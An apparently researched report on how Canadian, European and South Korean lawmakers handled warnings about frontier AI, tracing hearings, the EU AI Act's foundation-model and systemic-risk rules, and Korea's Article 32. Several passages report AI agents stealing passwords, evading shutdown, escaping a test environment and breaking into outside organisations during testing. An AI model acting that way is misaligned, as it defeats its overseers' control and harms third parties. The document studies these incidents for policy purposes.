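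The third panellist, Wyatt Tessari L'Allié, had warned the industry committee in 2024 about what smarter systems might one day do. This time he reported incidents, including AI agents that stole passwords and evaded shutdown while carrying out ordinary tasks. He asked Canada to lead talks on an AI treaty and to prepare for attacks that might shut down critical infrastructure. Like Raji and Hinton, he also wanted binding tests before release. Testing was the measure that witnesses could support whether they were worried about extinction, suicidal teenagers or biased benefit decisions.

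Carole Piovesan, a lawyer who advises companies on AI, testified to the House ethics committee after Leahy and Alfour. She preferred the British and Singaporean approach, in which regulators apply general principles in their own fields, and said regulating frontier AI differs from regulating an office assistant in a law firm. Hardy cited a 13% fall in hiring among 22- to 25-year-olds for roles that AI can easily do, and asked whether Parliament should stop companies from using AI instead of hiring people. Piovesan thought it could not and should not. When Barrett asked how far off superintelligence was, she said she was no technologist but had heard "decades away or less".

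Michael Geist, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, was most concerned about privacy and sovereignty when he testified with Bengio. DeRidder complained that C$240 million had gone indirectly to CoreWeave, an American company, for a data centre that a Canadian firm could have provided. Geist answered that Canadian ownership would not keep the data out of reach of American law, because any firm big enough to secure the data would have ties to the United States. He said that only stronger Canadian privacy law would help.

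Other committees focused mostly on harms like these. The Senate's human rights committee found in *Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* that AI's net effect on jobs was unclear, but warned that young people might find fewer entry-level positions. The Canadian Press (2026) reported that the House committee on the status of women spent four weeks on subjects such as sexualised deepfakes, domestic abuse and medical bias.

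### Less doubt, but not more scrutiny

In February 2024 Brad Vis had doubted that lawmakers could stop "20-year threats", and other members had compared similar testimony to horror films. Members of the ethics committee were more receptive in December 2025. Abdelhaq Sari, a Liberal, called Leahy and Alfour's presentations factual rather than alarming and said he could "only agree" about the risk. Thériault said some people would call it alarmist rhetoric and explained why he thought they were wrong. He then asked the witnesses whether they agreed that there was less time than people think, and they said they did.

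Most of the other questions were about what to do. Sari asked whether Canada should halt the development of dangerous systems or their use, given that foreign companies make most of them. The witnesses said development, because a superintelligence would be a computer file that could spread and nobody could reliably delete. Leslie Church, also a Liberal, asked how to improve the Canadian AI Safety Institute. Alfour replied that the institute could only observe, and that somebody should have the power to regulate. Jacob Mantle, a Conservative, asked about Solomon's promise to stop "over-indexing on warnings and regulation". One witness compared this to legalising Ponzi schemes, which is also very profitable in the short term.

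Members of all three parties treated the danger as real, a considerable change in less than two years, but they tested the evidence for it less than one might expect. Nobody asked Leahy which scientists had predicted superintelligence by 2030, or what would persuade him that he was wrong. Nobody put the case for scepticism to him either. An hour later, Piovesan told the same committee that leading researchers disagreed, and named Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning who expects AI to augment human intelligence rather than replace it. Part of the reason may be that members had no bill to consider. In 2024 they had to think about which companies a clause would affect and who would enforce it, so they had more reason to argue with witnesses.

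### The Senate's interim report

The Senate committee tabled its interim report, *Fuelled by Technology, Powered by Humanity*, on 18 June 2026. It contains seven recommendations, mostly on AI literacy, adoption, inclusion, jobs and data. The news release opened with the labour market. Burey, the deputy chair, said in it that "we stand at the precipice" and that superhuman AI would probably bring complex existential threats.

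The report gives the subject little space. One bullet point says that many experts, including inventors of critical AI technologies, had warned of an existential threat from AI approaching superintelligence. Its endnote quotes Hinton's "toast" remark, L'Allié, and a submission from the AI Futures Project, which argued that superintelligent AIs would have enough power to drive people to extinction if they wanted to. It also quotes John Menezes of Bell Cyber, who had said only that some systems were already considered too powerful or unpredictable to release widely. His claim is much weaker and does little to support the bullet point. The main text gives no probability or date and leaves out Hinton's figure of 20 years.

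In its plans for further work, however, the Standing Senate Committee on Social Affairs, Science and Technology said it might study how countries could cooperate and plan for emergencies in response to "the existential threat posed by the potential development of superintelligence". The senators described the threat in their own words and treated it as a priority.

Recommendation 5 asks the government to "urgently" develop a comprehensive legal framework for AI. The framework would require testing before release, create an independent regulator and follow the precautionary principle, under which governments do not wait for scientific certainty before acting on harm that may be serious or irreversible. That principle suits the argument about extinction, and the chapter quotes Hinton on viruses, lethal weapons and loss of control. But the committee did not say that developers should test for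 any of these dangers, so whether the recommendation would guard against catastrophe depends on what the tests cover. When the committee discussed testing in more detail, it singled out chatbots, probably in part because of the shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Senators had raised the shooting with Hinton because an AI company had chosen not to alert anyone about the killer.

Before the committee's report, the government had announced a new national strategy, *AI for All*, on 4 June and introduced Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, on 10 June. In the strategy, the government promises to work with other countries on safe AI. The bill would require chatbot services to keep users away from harmful content, though the senators noted that it was not meant to regulate AI more generally. The committee's notice to the Senate when it tabled the report did not include a request for a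 government response, which is needed to start the 150-day deadline.

| Study | Claim or request | Step reached | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| House ethics committee | Superintelligence could cause extinction, and Canada should seek a ban | Heard | Hearings up to February 2026 |
| House industry committee | Companies should have to show how they manage the risks of advanced AI | Heard | Bengio's testimony |
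| Senate social affairs committee | Superintelligence is an existential threat | Endorsed | The committee's plans for further work |
| Senate social affairs committee | People could use AI to create viruses | Recorded | Quotation from Hinton in the interim report |

The Canadian senators were more willing than Australian senators to endorse fears of superintelligence, but less willing to endorse fears of misuse. They may simply have left weapons to other committees, which they suggested were better placed to examine defence and national security.

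Dividing the work among so many committees studying AI at once has its own problems. Ste-Marie had asked Bengio whether the House should create a single committee on AI. Bengio thought it might be a good idea, provided that other committees kept working on matters such as jobs, children and disinformation. Legree (2026) reported in *MPs consider creating House committee on AI as tech dominates Parliament’s agenda* that by 1 December 2026 several parties were showing interest in a proposal for a permanent AI committee.

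## The European Parliament and foundation models in the AI Act

In June 2023, the European Parliament voted on rules for general-purpose systems similar to those that Canada's industry committee had before it but never voted on. The law that followed puts duties on the developers of the most capable models. In the EU, the Commission proposes a law, and the Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, each amend it. Parliament and Council negotiators then agree on a common text in closed meetings called trilogues.

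The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. Parliament's internal market and civil liberties committees handled it together. Their rapporteurs, the members who draft Parliament's position and lead its negotiating team, were Brando Benifei, an Italian social democrat, and Dragoş Tudorache, a Romanian liberal.

### A draft that regulated uses

The Commission's draft sorted AI systems by what people would use them for. *Parliament's negotiating position on the artificial intelligence act* (Madiega, 2023) described the risk levels for members. The draft banned a few uses, such as subliminal manipulation and most live facial recognition by police in public places. It allowed high-risk uses in fields such as education, employment and justice, but only if the system met certain requirements. Limited-risk systems had very light transparency duties.

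The draft Act based a system's risk level on its intended purpose, which the developer specified. As with Canada's bill, this suited software with a single use better than a general-purpose model like GPT-4. Most of the duties would have fallen on the company that turned such a model into a specific product, such as software that marks exams, even though that company had not chosen the training data and could not see how the model worked. The draft was also likely to miss the worst kinds of misuse, because developers would not list help with biological weapons as an intended purpose.

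In December 2022, within a week of ChatGPT's release, EU governments adopted a Council position that proposed applying some requirements to general-purpose systems but left the details to later implementing acts. Parliament was still working on its own position, so it had time to react to ChatGPT. Tudorache later told colleagues that generative AI built on foundation models, Parliament's term for general-purpose models, "took me by surprise and by storm".

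### What members had heard

Formal testimony mattered less in Brussels than in Canberra or Ottawa. A special committee on AI, chaired by Tudorache, had held hearings between 2020 and 2022, and the two lead committees held a public hearing on the draft in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT was released. Parliament's committees invite a few experts to such hearings and do not usually ask the public for written submissions. Most people who wanted to change the Act met members privately or published open letters. Transcripts of the private meetings are not published, so it is harder to establish who told members what.

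The Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter of March 2023, had been urging the EU since 2021 to cover general-purpose systems in the AI Act. On 17 April, the Act's two rapporteurs and ten other members working on it responded publicly to the letter with *A call to action on very powerful AI from the European Parliament* (2023). The twelve came from five political groups, from the Greens to the conservative ECR. They shared "some of the concerns" in the letter but disagreed with "some of its more alarmist statements", without saying which ones.

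They also said that they agreed with the letter's core message, which they took to be that powerful AI needed "significant political attention". This was a generous reading, since the letter's main demand was a six-month pause, which the members did not support. They promised instead to write rules for foundation models into the AI Act. They asked Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, and President Biden to convene a global summit on "very powerful" AI, and told AI companies to keep control over how their systems evolved. The members' own letter gave no timeline or probability and did not mention weapons or extinction. But it warned that inaction could widen the gap between AI development and "our ability to steer it", which is close to a concern about loss of control.

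A different group had made a similar request a few days earlier. SiliconANGLE's *European lawmakers call for tighter controls on powerful general-purpose AI* (2023) noted that prominent AI experts had called on the EU to widen its framework. That appeal came from the AI Now Institute, a research organisation in New York, and its signatories included Timnit Gebru, who had publicly criticised the pause letter for distracting from present harms. They were concerned about bias, exploited data and companies using disclaimers to pass responsibility to their customers. People who disagreed sharply about extinction could therefore agree on wanting duties for the model's developer, and members did not have to choose between them.

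Companies wanted a narrower law. OpenAI had told EU officials in 2022 that GPT-3 was not in itself a high-risk system, and Parliament eventually accepted that point for foundation models as a class. Human rights groups concentrated on other parts of the Act. In April 2023, ahead of the committee vote planned for 11 May, Amnesty International (2023) and its partners called on Parliament to protect human rights, mostly in policing, migration and surveillance. Their campaign influenced members' public debate much more than the safety groups did.

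### Article 28b, duty by duty

The committees adopted their report by 84 votes to 7, with 12 abstentions. The full Parliament adopted its position on 14 June by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *AI Act, MEPs adopt their position*. The new rules for foundation models were in Article 28b of the text, which the European Parliament (2024) later published in the EU's Official Journal.

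Parliament's definition, as quoted by the legal blog Inside Privacy, described a foundation model as one "trained on broad data at scale", designed for generality of output and adaptable to many distinctive tasks. Members excluded models for a narrower set of applications because they thought these were easier to interpret and predict. Lawyers at Fieldfisher compared foundation models to the rails on which applications such as ChatGPT run. Article 28b applied to the foundation models themselves, and a developer had to comply before release, whether it sold the model, built it into a product, offered it online or gave it away under an open-source licence.

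Four of the duties in the second paragraph bear on severe risk:

- **Risk reduction (a).** The developer had to show that it had identified and reduced "reasonably foreseeable risks" to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law. It had to do this before and throughout development, with methods such as the involvement of independent experts, and document any risks that it could not remove.
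- **Design (c).** The model had to reach "appropriate levels" of performance, predictability, interpretability, corrigibility, safety and cybersecurity throughout its life. The developer had to check this through extensive testing and evaluations involving independent experts.
- **Quality management (f).** The developer needed an internal system for ensuring and documenting that it complied, but could experiment with how to set one up.
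- **Registration (g).** The developer had to enter the model in a public EU database.

AI safety researchers use "corrigibility" to mean that a system lets people correct it or shut it down. Its inclusion makes paragraph (c) the closest thing in the article to a duty against loss of control. The article does not define the word or specify how much corrigibility is appropriate. Nobody knew how to measure it reliably in 2023, and members admitted in a recital (an explanatory paragraph before an EU law's articles) that third-party auditing methods were "still under development".

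The duty to reduce risks was more practical, but Article 28b set no level of risk at which a company would have to stop. A developer that had done its analysis and documented the remaining dangers could apparently release the model however serious they were. The article also did not mention weapons, self-replication or autonomous action, so a developer and a regulator could have disagreed about whether such dangers were reasonably foreseeable.

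The remaining duties had other aims. Under (b), developers could use only datasets they had examined for suitable sources and possible bias. Under (d), they had to reduce energy use and waste, and build models so that people could measure their consumption, once the relevant standards existed. Under (e), they had to write technical documentation and clear instructions for companies building on their models, which dealt with the problem of the exam-marking company. They also had to keep the documentation available to authorities for ten years.

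Developers of generative models also had to tell people when they were dealing with AI, train the model with safeguards against illegal content, and publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the copyrighted material in its training data. Some industry representatives called the transparency requirements for training data "technically infeasible", according to Knowledge Ecology International's *New EU AI legislation*. Developers collect vast amounts of text from the internet and often cannot tell who owns it, so the objection has some force against listing individual works, but less against publishing a summary.

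Parliament also proposed that a new, independent AI Office issue guidelines on when training a foundation model counts as a "large training run", keep a record of known runs of that size, and report every year on the "development, proliferation, and use" of foundation models. Members did not suggest how many operations would make a training run large. But they had accepted that a regulator could use the scale of training to decide which models to watch, several months before anyone proposed the threshold in the final law.

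The public database would have gone further than the registry that Gillian Hadfield and Yoshua Bengio requested in Canada the following winter, because anyone could have searched it and it would have covered every foundation model, not just the largest.

### Extinction in the plenary debate

*Législation sur l'intelligence artificielle (débat)* (2023) records the European Parliament's debate on the day before the vote, in which several dozen members spoke. Most of the disagreement was about whether police should be able to use live facial recognition to find missing children and stop terrorist attacks. A few members talked about extinction or loss of control, two weeks after the Center for AI Safety published its statement on extinction.

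Benifei opened by describing repeated warnings, often from the technology companies themselves, about sentient algorithms wiping out humanity. Europe, he said in Italian, had meanwhile worked on a response to the risks that already exist, not futuristic ones. He presented the rules for systems like ChatGPT as a way to get transparency and reduce discrimination and illegal content. In a statement reprinted in the Bulgarian Industrial Association's *MEPS READY TO NEGOTIATE FIRST-EVER RULES FOR SAFE AND TRANSPARENT AI*, he was slightly less dismissive, referring to the risks that AI "is starting to pose". Benifei, one of the two people who had led the work on Article 28b, therefore did not regard it mainly as protection against catastrophe.

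Alexandra Geese, a German Green, took extinction more seriously. She said that half of all AI researchers in a 2022 survey saw a 10% chance that AI could lead to human extinction, and asked who would board a plane with those odds of crashing. Her figure was less solid than it sounded, because the survey, by the research group AI Impacts, had a response rate of about 17% and the median answer was 5% or 10% depending on the wording of the question. Geese then turned to disinformation and deepfakes, her main example of what the rules for large models should prevent.

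Elżbieta Kruk, a Polish conservative, came closest to repeating the pause letter. She told members that scientists were warning of ever more powerful digital minds that not even their creators could fully control, and that Europe must not risk losing control of its civilisation. Francesca Donato, an independent from Italy, also cited the letter and said that doubts remained about AI developing out of control. Neither proposed an amendment in her speech, though both hoped that other countries would pass similar laws.

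Only Philippe Olivier, of the far-right ID group, gave dates. He said specialists expected machines to surpass human intelligence in 2029 and to be a billion times more intelligent than all human brains by 2045. Both predictions match long-standing forecasts by the American inventor Ray Kurzweil, whom Olivier did not name. Olivier used them to argue that Europe was becoming a digital third-world country and had to catch up, whereas safety witnesses usually cite such dates as a reason for caution.

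Barry Andrews, an Irish liberal, accepted the warning but drew the opposite conclusion from the safety groups. He quoted Geoffrey Hinton's view that AI presents "an existential threat to humanity", but pointed out that people had invented nuclear weapons and genocide without AI. He argued that the law should therefore focus on "the intended use of the technology and not on the technology itself". The next day, Parliament adopted Article 28b, which regulated the technology itself. Andrews's history is right, but it only weakly supports his conclusion. If people are capable of terrible things, there is more reason to worry about a model that would help them, whatever use its developer intended.

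Other members were tired of the warnings. Axel Voss, a German Christian Democrat who had signed the April letter, complained about proposals driven by fear. Dita Charanzová, a Czech liberal, compared AI to a hammer, which people can hit their fingers with but do not ban. Clare Daly, of the Left, told members not to "believe the hype" about AI's benefits and expected governments to use AI for surveillance and control. Thierry Breton, the commissioner in charge of the draft, and Javier Zarzalejos, a Spanish conservative, both ruled out a pause.

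Nobody in the debate challenged Geese's survey or Olivier's dates. Members had about a minute each and the list of speakers was long, so they had little chance to question one another, and there were no witnesses to cross-examine.

### The negotiations of late 2023

The first trilogue began on the evening of the vote. Agence Europe reported that political negotiations would follow on 18 July, and that Benifei wanted parts of the law, possibly those on generative AI, to apply early. Breton had told members that the Act would not take effect until 2026.

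Lobbyists now addressed a small group of negotiators. In a September paper, Microsoft (2023) asked them to delete the Council's approach to general-purpose systems and keep Parliament's concept of foundation models, but with a narrower definition and "feasible" requirements. A clear boundary between models and products is valuable to a company that develops models and sells products built on them. On 23 October, the day before another trilogue, Amnesty International's jointly signed *Parliament must stand strong on AI Act fundamental rights protections* (2023) urged Benifei and Tudorache to resist pressure over policing, migration and national security. Parliament was defending foundation-model rules and limits on surveillance in the same negotiations, so it might have had to give up some of one to keep the other.

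Spain, which held the Council's presidency, had suggested dividing models into tiers, with the strictest duties for the most capable. Negotiators seemed close to agreement in late October. But at a meeting on 10 November, France, Germany and Italy opposed any binding rules for foundation models, and Parliament's representatives left early. In a joint paper about a week later, the three governments proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct". Developers would not face penalties at first, but they would publish model cards, which are short documents describing what a model can do and where it fails.

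The three governments argued that risk comes from how people apply AI, so the law should regulate applications. They also wanted to protect Europe's few developers of large models, particularly Mistral AI in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany, both of which had lobbied against the rules. The economic argument was reasonable against Article 28b, which put the same duties on a start-up as on Google. It was much weaker against the Spanish plan, because a high enough threshold would have exempted most European companies. The argument about applications had a familiar weakness, since a small company cannot fix a dangerous model it has bought from a large one. A voluntary code also does not bind a developer that refuses to sign it.

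The disagreement was mainly about competitiveness and had little to do with whether AI might cause a catastrophe. All three governments had signed the Bletchley Declaration, with its warning of catastrophic harm, less than two weeks before the meeting broke down.

The negotiators reached a deal on 8 December after three days of talks. Parliament kept binding rules for models, and the governments got the duties about severe risk limited to a small number of those models. Parliament approved the final text on 13 March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions, and it entered into force that August.

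| Parliament's position, June 2023 | Final Act, 2024 |
|---|---|
| All foundation-model developers assess and reduce foreseeable risks | Only developers of models with systemic risk |
| Appropriate interpretability and corrigibility | No equivalent duty |
| Appropriate cybersecurity for all models | Only for models with systemic risk |
| Every model in a public database | Developers notify the Commission, which publishes a list, of models with systemic risk |
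| Reduce energy use | Document energy use |
| Summary of copyrighted training data | Summary of all training content, and a policy for respecting copyright |
| Independent AI Office | AI Office inside the Commission |

The final Act uses the term "general-purpose AI model". Negotiators strengthened the copyright provisions and removed the only duty that referred to correcting or shutting down a model.

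### Systemic risk and the 10²⁵ threshold

The final Act defines systemic risk as a risk specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. The risk must be able to spread at scale and must have a significant impact on the EU market because of the models' reach, or because of foreseeable harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models, so the threshold rises as the technology improves.

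Regulators can't measure high-impact capabilities directly, so Article 51 presumes that a model has them if its developer used more than 10²⁵ operations to train it. This total includes the main training run, later fine-tuning, and the generation of synthetic training data. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will.

A developer can argue that a model above the threshold exceptionally poses no systemic risk, but the Commission may reject the argument. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, for example after an alert from its scientific panel of independent experts. Its criteria include the model's size, data, abilities and number of users. This power partly answers the objection that a smaller model may become just as dangerous, though it depends on someone noticing such a model. The Commission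 can also change the threshold without a new law.

A developer whose model poses systemic risk has four additional duties under Article 55:

1. Evaluate the model with up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make it do something dangerous.
2. Assess and reduce systemic risks that may come from developing, releasing or using it.
3. Keep track of serious incidents and report them, with possible remedies, to the AI Office without undue delay.
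4. Protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattacks.

Models released under an open-source licence are not exempt from these duties. But developers do not need the Commission's permission to release a model, so the Act falls short of the permits that Bengio wanted in Canada.

### How loss of control entered the law

The Act addresses loss of control in recital 110, though the phrase "loss of control" does not appear in its articles. The recital lists the kinds of systemic risk that lawmakers had in mind, including lower barriers to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, offensive cyber capabilities, models that copy themselves or train other models, and "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". Recitals create no duties, but courts and regulators use them to interpret the articles. A developer would have difficulty arguing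 that the systemic risks in Article 55 exclude a risk that recital 110 names.

Negotiators seem to have taken the recital's list of risks from agreements between governments rather than from anything a witness had told Parliament. The phrase about issues of control is in the Bletchley Declaration. Most of the rest of the list, including weapons and self-replication, follows the code of conduct for AI developers that the G7 governments published on 30 October 2023. The recital attributes these concerns to "international approaches", and none of them had appeared in Article 28b in June. Campaigners and scientists had, however, helped to put them on the agenda of those governments.

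The details are in a code of practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. Independent experts drafted it with comments from about a thousand participants, and Bengio chaired one of the drafting groups. The code's chapter on safety and security requires companies to examine four systemic risks in every case: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. The code lists deception, self-replication and a model's resistance to having its goals changed as possible sources of loss of control.

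A company that signs this chapter promises to define in advance how much risk it will accept, to continue developing a model or release it only if the risk is below that level, and in most cases to bring in external evaluators. Article 28b did not specify a level of risk at which a company had to stop. But each company writes its own criteria for acceptable risk, and signing is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. A company that does not sign must still comply with the Act and show the Commission in some other way that it complies.

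The change of emphasis annoyed some of the legislators who had negotiated the Act. When a March 2025 draft of the code made it optional to assess several risks to fundamental rights and democracy, they complained to the Commission that it was rewriting their law. In 2023, Benifei had contrasted real dangers with futuristic ones. Two years later, the code required companies to assess loss of control and put discrimination on a longer list of risks for them to consider.

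### Enforcement in 2026

The duties for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission has only been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, evaluate models and restrict them. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to Faisal (2026), in *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic*.

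The Commission's first cases came from two incidents that summer. OpenAI's agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model had gained access to three outside organisations during testing. Both companies voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office considered them insufficient and sent formal requests for information. *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) first reported this, and *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) described it in more detail. The requests covered security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. One question was whether the companies run models in environments that the models cannot break out of.

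Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, announced the requests in Dublin on 14 October without naming the companies. Bot Mutiny quoted her as saying that AI "must remain under human direction, oversight and control". Virkkunen had spoken in the June 2023 debate as a member of the European Parliament. She defended classifying AI by its use, gave university places, jobs and bank loans as examples of decisions that needed stricter checks, and did not mention loss of control.

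Bloomberg reported on 4 December 2026 that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or in January. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that the Commission would confirm only that it was assessing the companies' replies. The Commission had also asked whether the agents had affected any organisations based in the EU.

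The investigations may depend on the Act's exemption for research, testing or development of a model before its release, which does not cover "testing in real world conditions". Some lawyers argue that the exemption covers both incidents because they happened during the companies' testing. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents might still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research.

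Both sides can find support in the text. The exemption is broad, and its exception for real-world testing doesn't fit this case well, because the Act defines such testing as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory, to collect data, and OpenAI did not intend its agents to attack Hugging Face. But Article 55 expressly covers systemic risks that come from *developing* a model, and recital 110 adds that they can arise at any point in its life. Those words would mean very little if the law only applied after release. The Commission's case is probably strongest if the model, or an earlier version of it, was already on the European market, since its developer then clearly had duties under Article 55.

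Parliament is partly responsible for the problem. Its 2023 position asked for research to be exempt so that the Act would "respect freedom of scientific research", which was sensible for universities. But it also wanted developers to reduce risks "prior and throughout development", and it did not explain how both provisions would apply when a company's own research was the source of the danger. Loss of control is most likely to cause trouble during this research, when a company is testing its newest model and has not yet added all the safeguards meant for the public.

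### Place on the uptake scale

| Claim or request | Step reached | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| People could use the most capable models to build weapons or attack computer systems | Enacted | Article 55, read with recital 110 |
| People could lose control of such models | Enacted | Article 55, read with recital 110 |
| Developers should have duties for general-purpose models whatever their use | Enacted | Final Act, after Article 28b |
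| AI could cause human extinction | Heard | The pause and extinction letters, repeated by members in debate |
| Laboratories should pause the training of larger models | Heard | The pause letter; the April letter offered rules instead |

The AI Act only barely covers loss of control. Its binding provision, Article 55, addresses systemic risk in general, and loss of control is mentioned only in a recital and a voluntary code. Until a court or the Commission applies Article 55 to a case involving loss of control, it will be unclear how much the article requires.

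The "heard" entries are also generous, because the two letters were addressed to the public and not to Parliament. However, members clearly knew what the letters said and answered one of them in writing.

Parliament deserves much of the credit for making the law apply to models, since it proposed detailed duties when the Council had postponed them and held out when three of the largest member states wanted to remove them. It is less clear how much credit the safety groups deserve. The Future of Life Institute had wanted the Act to cover general-purpose systems before most members had heard of such systems, and members responded to its pause letter with a public promise, which they kept. But critics of the letter also wanted these systems covered, and legislators had seen in ChatGPT a product that the original draft did not cover.

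## South Korea's AI Basic Act and its duty for the largest models

Article 32 of South Korea's AI Basic Act creates a specific duty for developers of large models. The National Assembly passed the act on 26 December 2024, and it took effect on 22 January 2026. The Assembly created this duty with hardly any public argument, whereas European negotiators argued for months about whether such developers should have duties of their own. The article covers AI above a training compute threshold, which the government has set at ten times the EU's.

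### Nineteen bills

The Assembly had been discussing an AI law since July 2020, according to the OECD's *Basic Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). An earlier bill lapsed when the Assembly's term ended in May 2024. By late November, members of the new Assembly had introduced 19 bills. Five came from the ruling conservative People Power Party, twelve from the opposition and two from members of both camps, according to a list of sponsors in the law firm Shin & Kim's briefing on the act, *AI 기본법 제정안 국회 본회의 통과* (2024). The science and technology committee merged the bills into one text on 26 November.

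The ruling party stressed industrial promotion and the opposition Democratic Party stressed safety, according to The Korea Times' *First public hearing on AI law held in National Assembly* (2024). On 31 October four civil society groups, including People's Solidarity for Participatory Democracy, published a comparison of the 11 pending bills, *인공지능 법안에 대한 시민사회 의견서* (2024) ("Civil society opinion on the AI bills"). They found that most leaned towards industry, whichever party had written them. Only one bill would have banned any kind of AI, and none set a penalty for companies that neglected their duties for high-risk systems.

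### The hearing of 24 September 2024

The committee had ten bills before it when it held its public hearing. Choi Kyung-jin, a law professor at Gachon University and president of the Korean Artificial Intelligence Law Association, made the most detailed case for promoting AI. He asked for three exceptions to existing law that would have given developers more data, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Special Measures Needed Such as Personal Data Regulation Sandbox*. Companies would be allowed to train models on personal information in a secure environment, and to use copyrighted works without consent if they paid a low but reasonable price afterwards. Public bodies would license data that they had withheld for privacy reasons, and the company that trained on it would be responsible for any leak. Choi wanted the act to contain only basic principles, with detailed rules for each sector to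 follow.

Bae Kyung-hoon, who ran LG's AI research institute, also wanted a minimal law. He told members that LG already had a red team looking for weaknesses in its models, and that a company that loses its customers' trust will not survive. The need for trust is a good reason to expect companies to fix faults that their customers notice, but it is less reassuring about an engineered pathogen, since most of the victims would not be customers. Bae also said that regulation should focus on preventing misuse "rather than the technology itself", which would leave little room for a duty based on a model's size. In 2025 he became science minister, heading the ministry that decides which models Article 32 covers.

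Ko Hwan-gyeong, a lawyer, mainly wanted the act to fit with foreign laws. He advised members to study how the EU's AI Act and President Biden's executive order defined AI, so they would not regulate more software than they intended.

Yoo Seung-ik, a research professor at Handong University and deputy director of People's Solidarity for Participatory Democracy, pressed harder for regulation than any other witness. He said the bills did not make clear who had to comply, what they had to do, or where people harmed by AI could complain. He reminded members that the National Human Rights Commission had recommended an independent supervisor, and he did not think the newly launched National AI Committee amounted to one.

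Neither newspaper reports anyone at the hearing mentioning extinction, weapons of mass destruction or loss of control. The closest thing to a safety warning in The Korea Times is civic groups' concern about deepfakes. Newspapers leave out most of what people say at a hearing, so they could have omitted a brief remark, but they would probably have reported a witness telling members that AI might kill everyone.

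In a 2024 report for the Software Policy & Research Institute, Yoo Jae-heung, Noh Jae-won and colleagues wrote that even AI experts were warning of a superintelligence that could escape control and threaten humanity's existence. That May, South Korea co-hosted an international summit on AI safety, where it announced plans for a safety institute. Officials therefore knew the argument well, and members of the National Assembly could have asked about it.

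### Where the duty came from

Article 32 originated in bills that members introduced before and after the hearing. Jeong Jeom-sik of the ruling party had proposed a duty to ensure the safety of generative AI at least twelve weeks before the hearing, since the four groups criticised his bill in an opinion of 1 July. Kim Woo-young, a Democrat, proposed that developers of high-risk general-purpose models should report on their training data, safety evaluations and cybersecurity. Nine of the 11 bills contained nothing similar, and it is a little surprising that one of the two exceptions came from the party that put promotion first.

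The groups thought Jeong's duty was too narrow, because companies would also use general-purpose models to make predictions and decisions. They wanted a safety duty for the developers of any general-purpose AI above a threshold, and pointed to the rules in Europe and the United States. The final article is close to this request, but the groups did not say what the threshold should measure, and their comparison does not mention training compute in either bill.

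It is therefore unclear who proposed using compute. It may have been in Jeong's or Kim's bill, or in one of the eight bills that the comparison did not cover. The committee may also have added it when it merged the texts. The committee did add some new material then, because Park Jun-tae of the ruling party later complained that none of the original bills had given the ministry its power to investigate companies.

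As examples of harm, the groups cited a bank that had dismissed 240 call-centre workers after introducing an AI service and an industrial robot that had crushed a worker after mistaking him for a box. They wanted a duty on large models to protect people from harms like these. The most likely precedents for Article 32 are foreign. The EU had just adopted a compute threshold, and Biden's order of October 2023 had used the same threshold that South Korea later chose.

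### Two later debates

The bill reached the Legislation and Judiciary Committee on 17 December 2024, two weeks after President Yoon Suk-yeol briefly imposed martial law. It exempts AI for defence and national security, and leaves the government to define those terms by decree. Kim Yong-min of the Democratic Party objected that the exemption could cover almost anything. He said somebody had tracked lawmakers' locations during the recent "insurrection", and asked whether AI could be used to do this. Yoo Sang-im, then the science minister, answered that defence needed a separate law, according to The Asia Business Daily's *AI Basic Act Passes Judiciary Committee*.

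Kim's point matters for catastrophic risk, although Kim did not put it that way, because a model developed for the armed forces may be exempt from Article 32 however powerful it is. The rest of the reported debate was about investigations and copyright. An official from the culture ministry asked for developers to disclose their training data. Yoo told the committee that the acting president had settled the matter that morning and that the official had bypassed the hierarchy.

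Companies were mostly satisfied with the act before it passed. One industry official said that it "contains only basic content, so there is little disagreement", according to The Asia Business Daily's *Only the National Assembly Plenary Session Remains for the 'AI Basic Act'*. Companies grew more concerned after it passed. On 25 February 2025, Park Seong-ho, who chaired the Korea Internet Corporations Association, asked the science committee to introduce the support for industry first and delay the regulations by two to three years. He argued that South Korea would be the first country to apply such a law in full, and that doing so at once would burden the whole industry.

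Park's specific complaints, reported in The Asia Business Daily's *Now is the Korean AI Golden Time*, concerned other parts of the act. He thought the rules on labelling AI-generated content allowed too few exemptions, and there was concern that a competitor could trigger an inspection with a false complaint. Choi, testifying again, said that nobody could be sure what counted as "high-impact" AI, the act's term for systems used in fields such as health care, energy and hiring. The newspaper does not list Article 32 among the provisions that worried industry. Korean companies had little reason to fear it, because the first models to reach a high threshold were likely to be American. The minister told the same meeting that South Korea was more than a year behind the United States.

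The government gave Park part of what he wanted. According to *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* (Jie, 2026), the government will not investigate companies or impose sanctions for at least the first year, and it may extend this period.

### What Article 32 requires

A company covered by the article has three tasks:

1. Identify, assess and reduce risks at every stage of the AI's life, which includes development as well as use.
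2. Set up a system to monitor and respond to safety incidents.
3. Send the results to the science minister.

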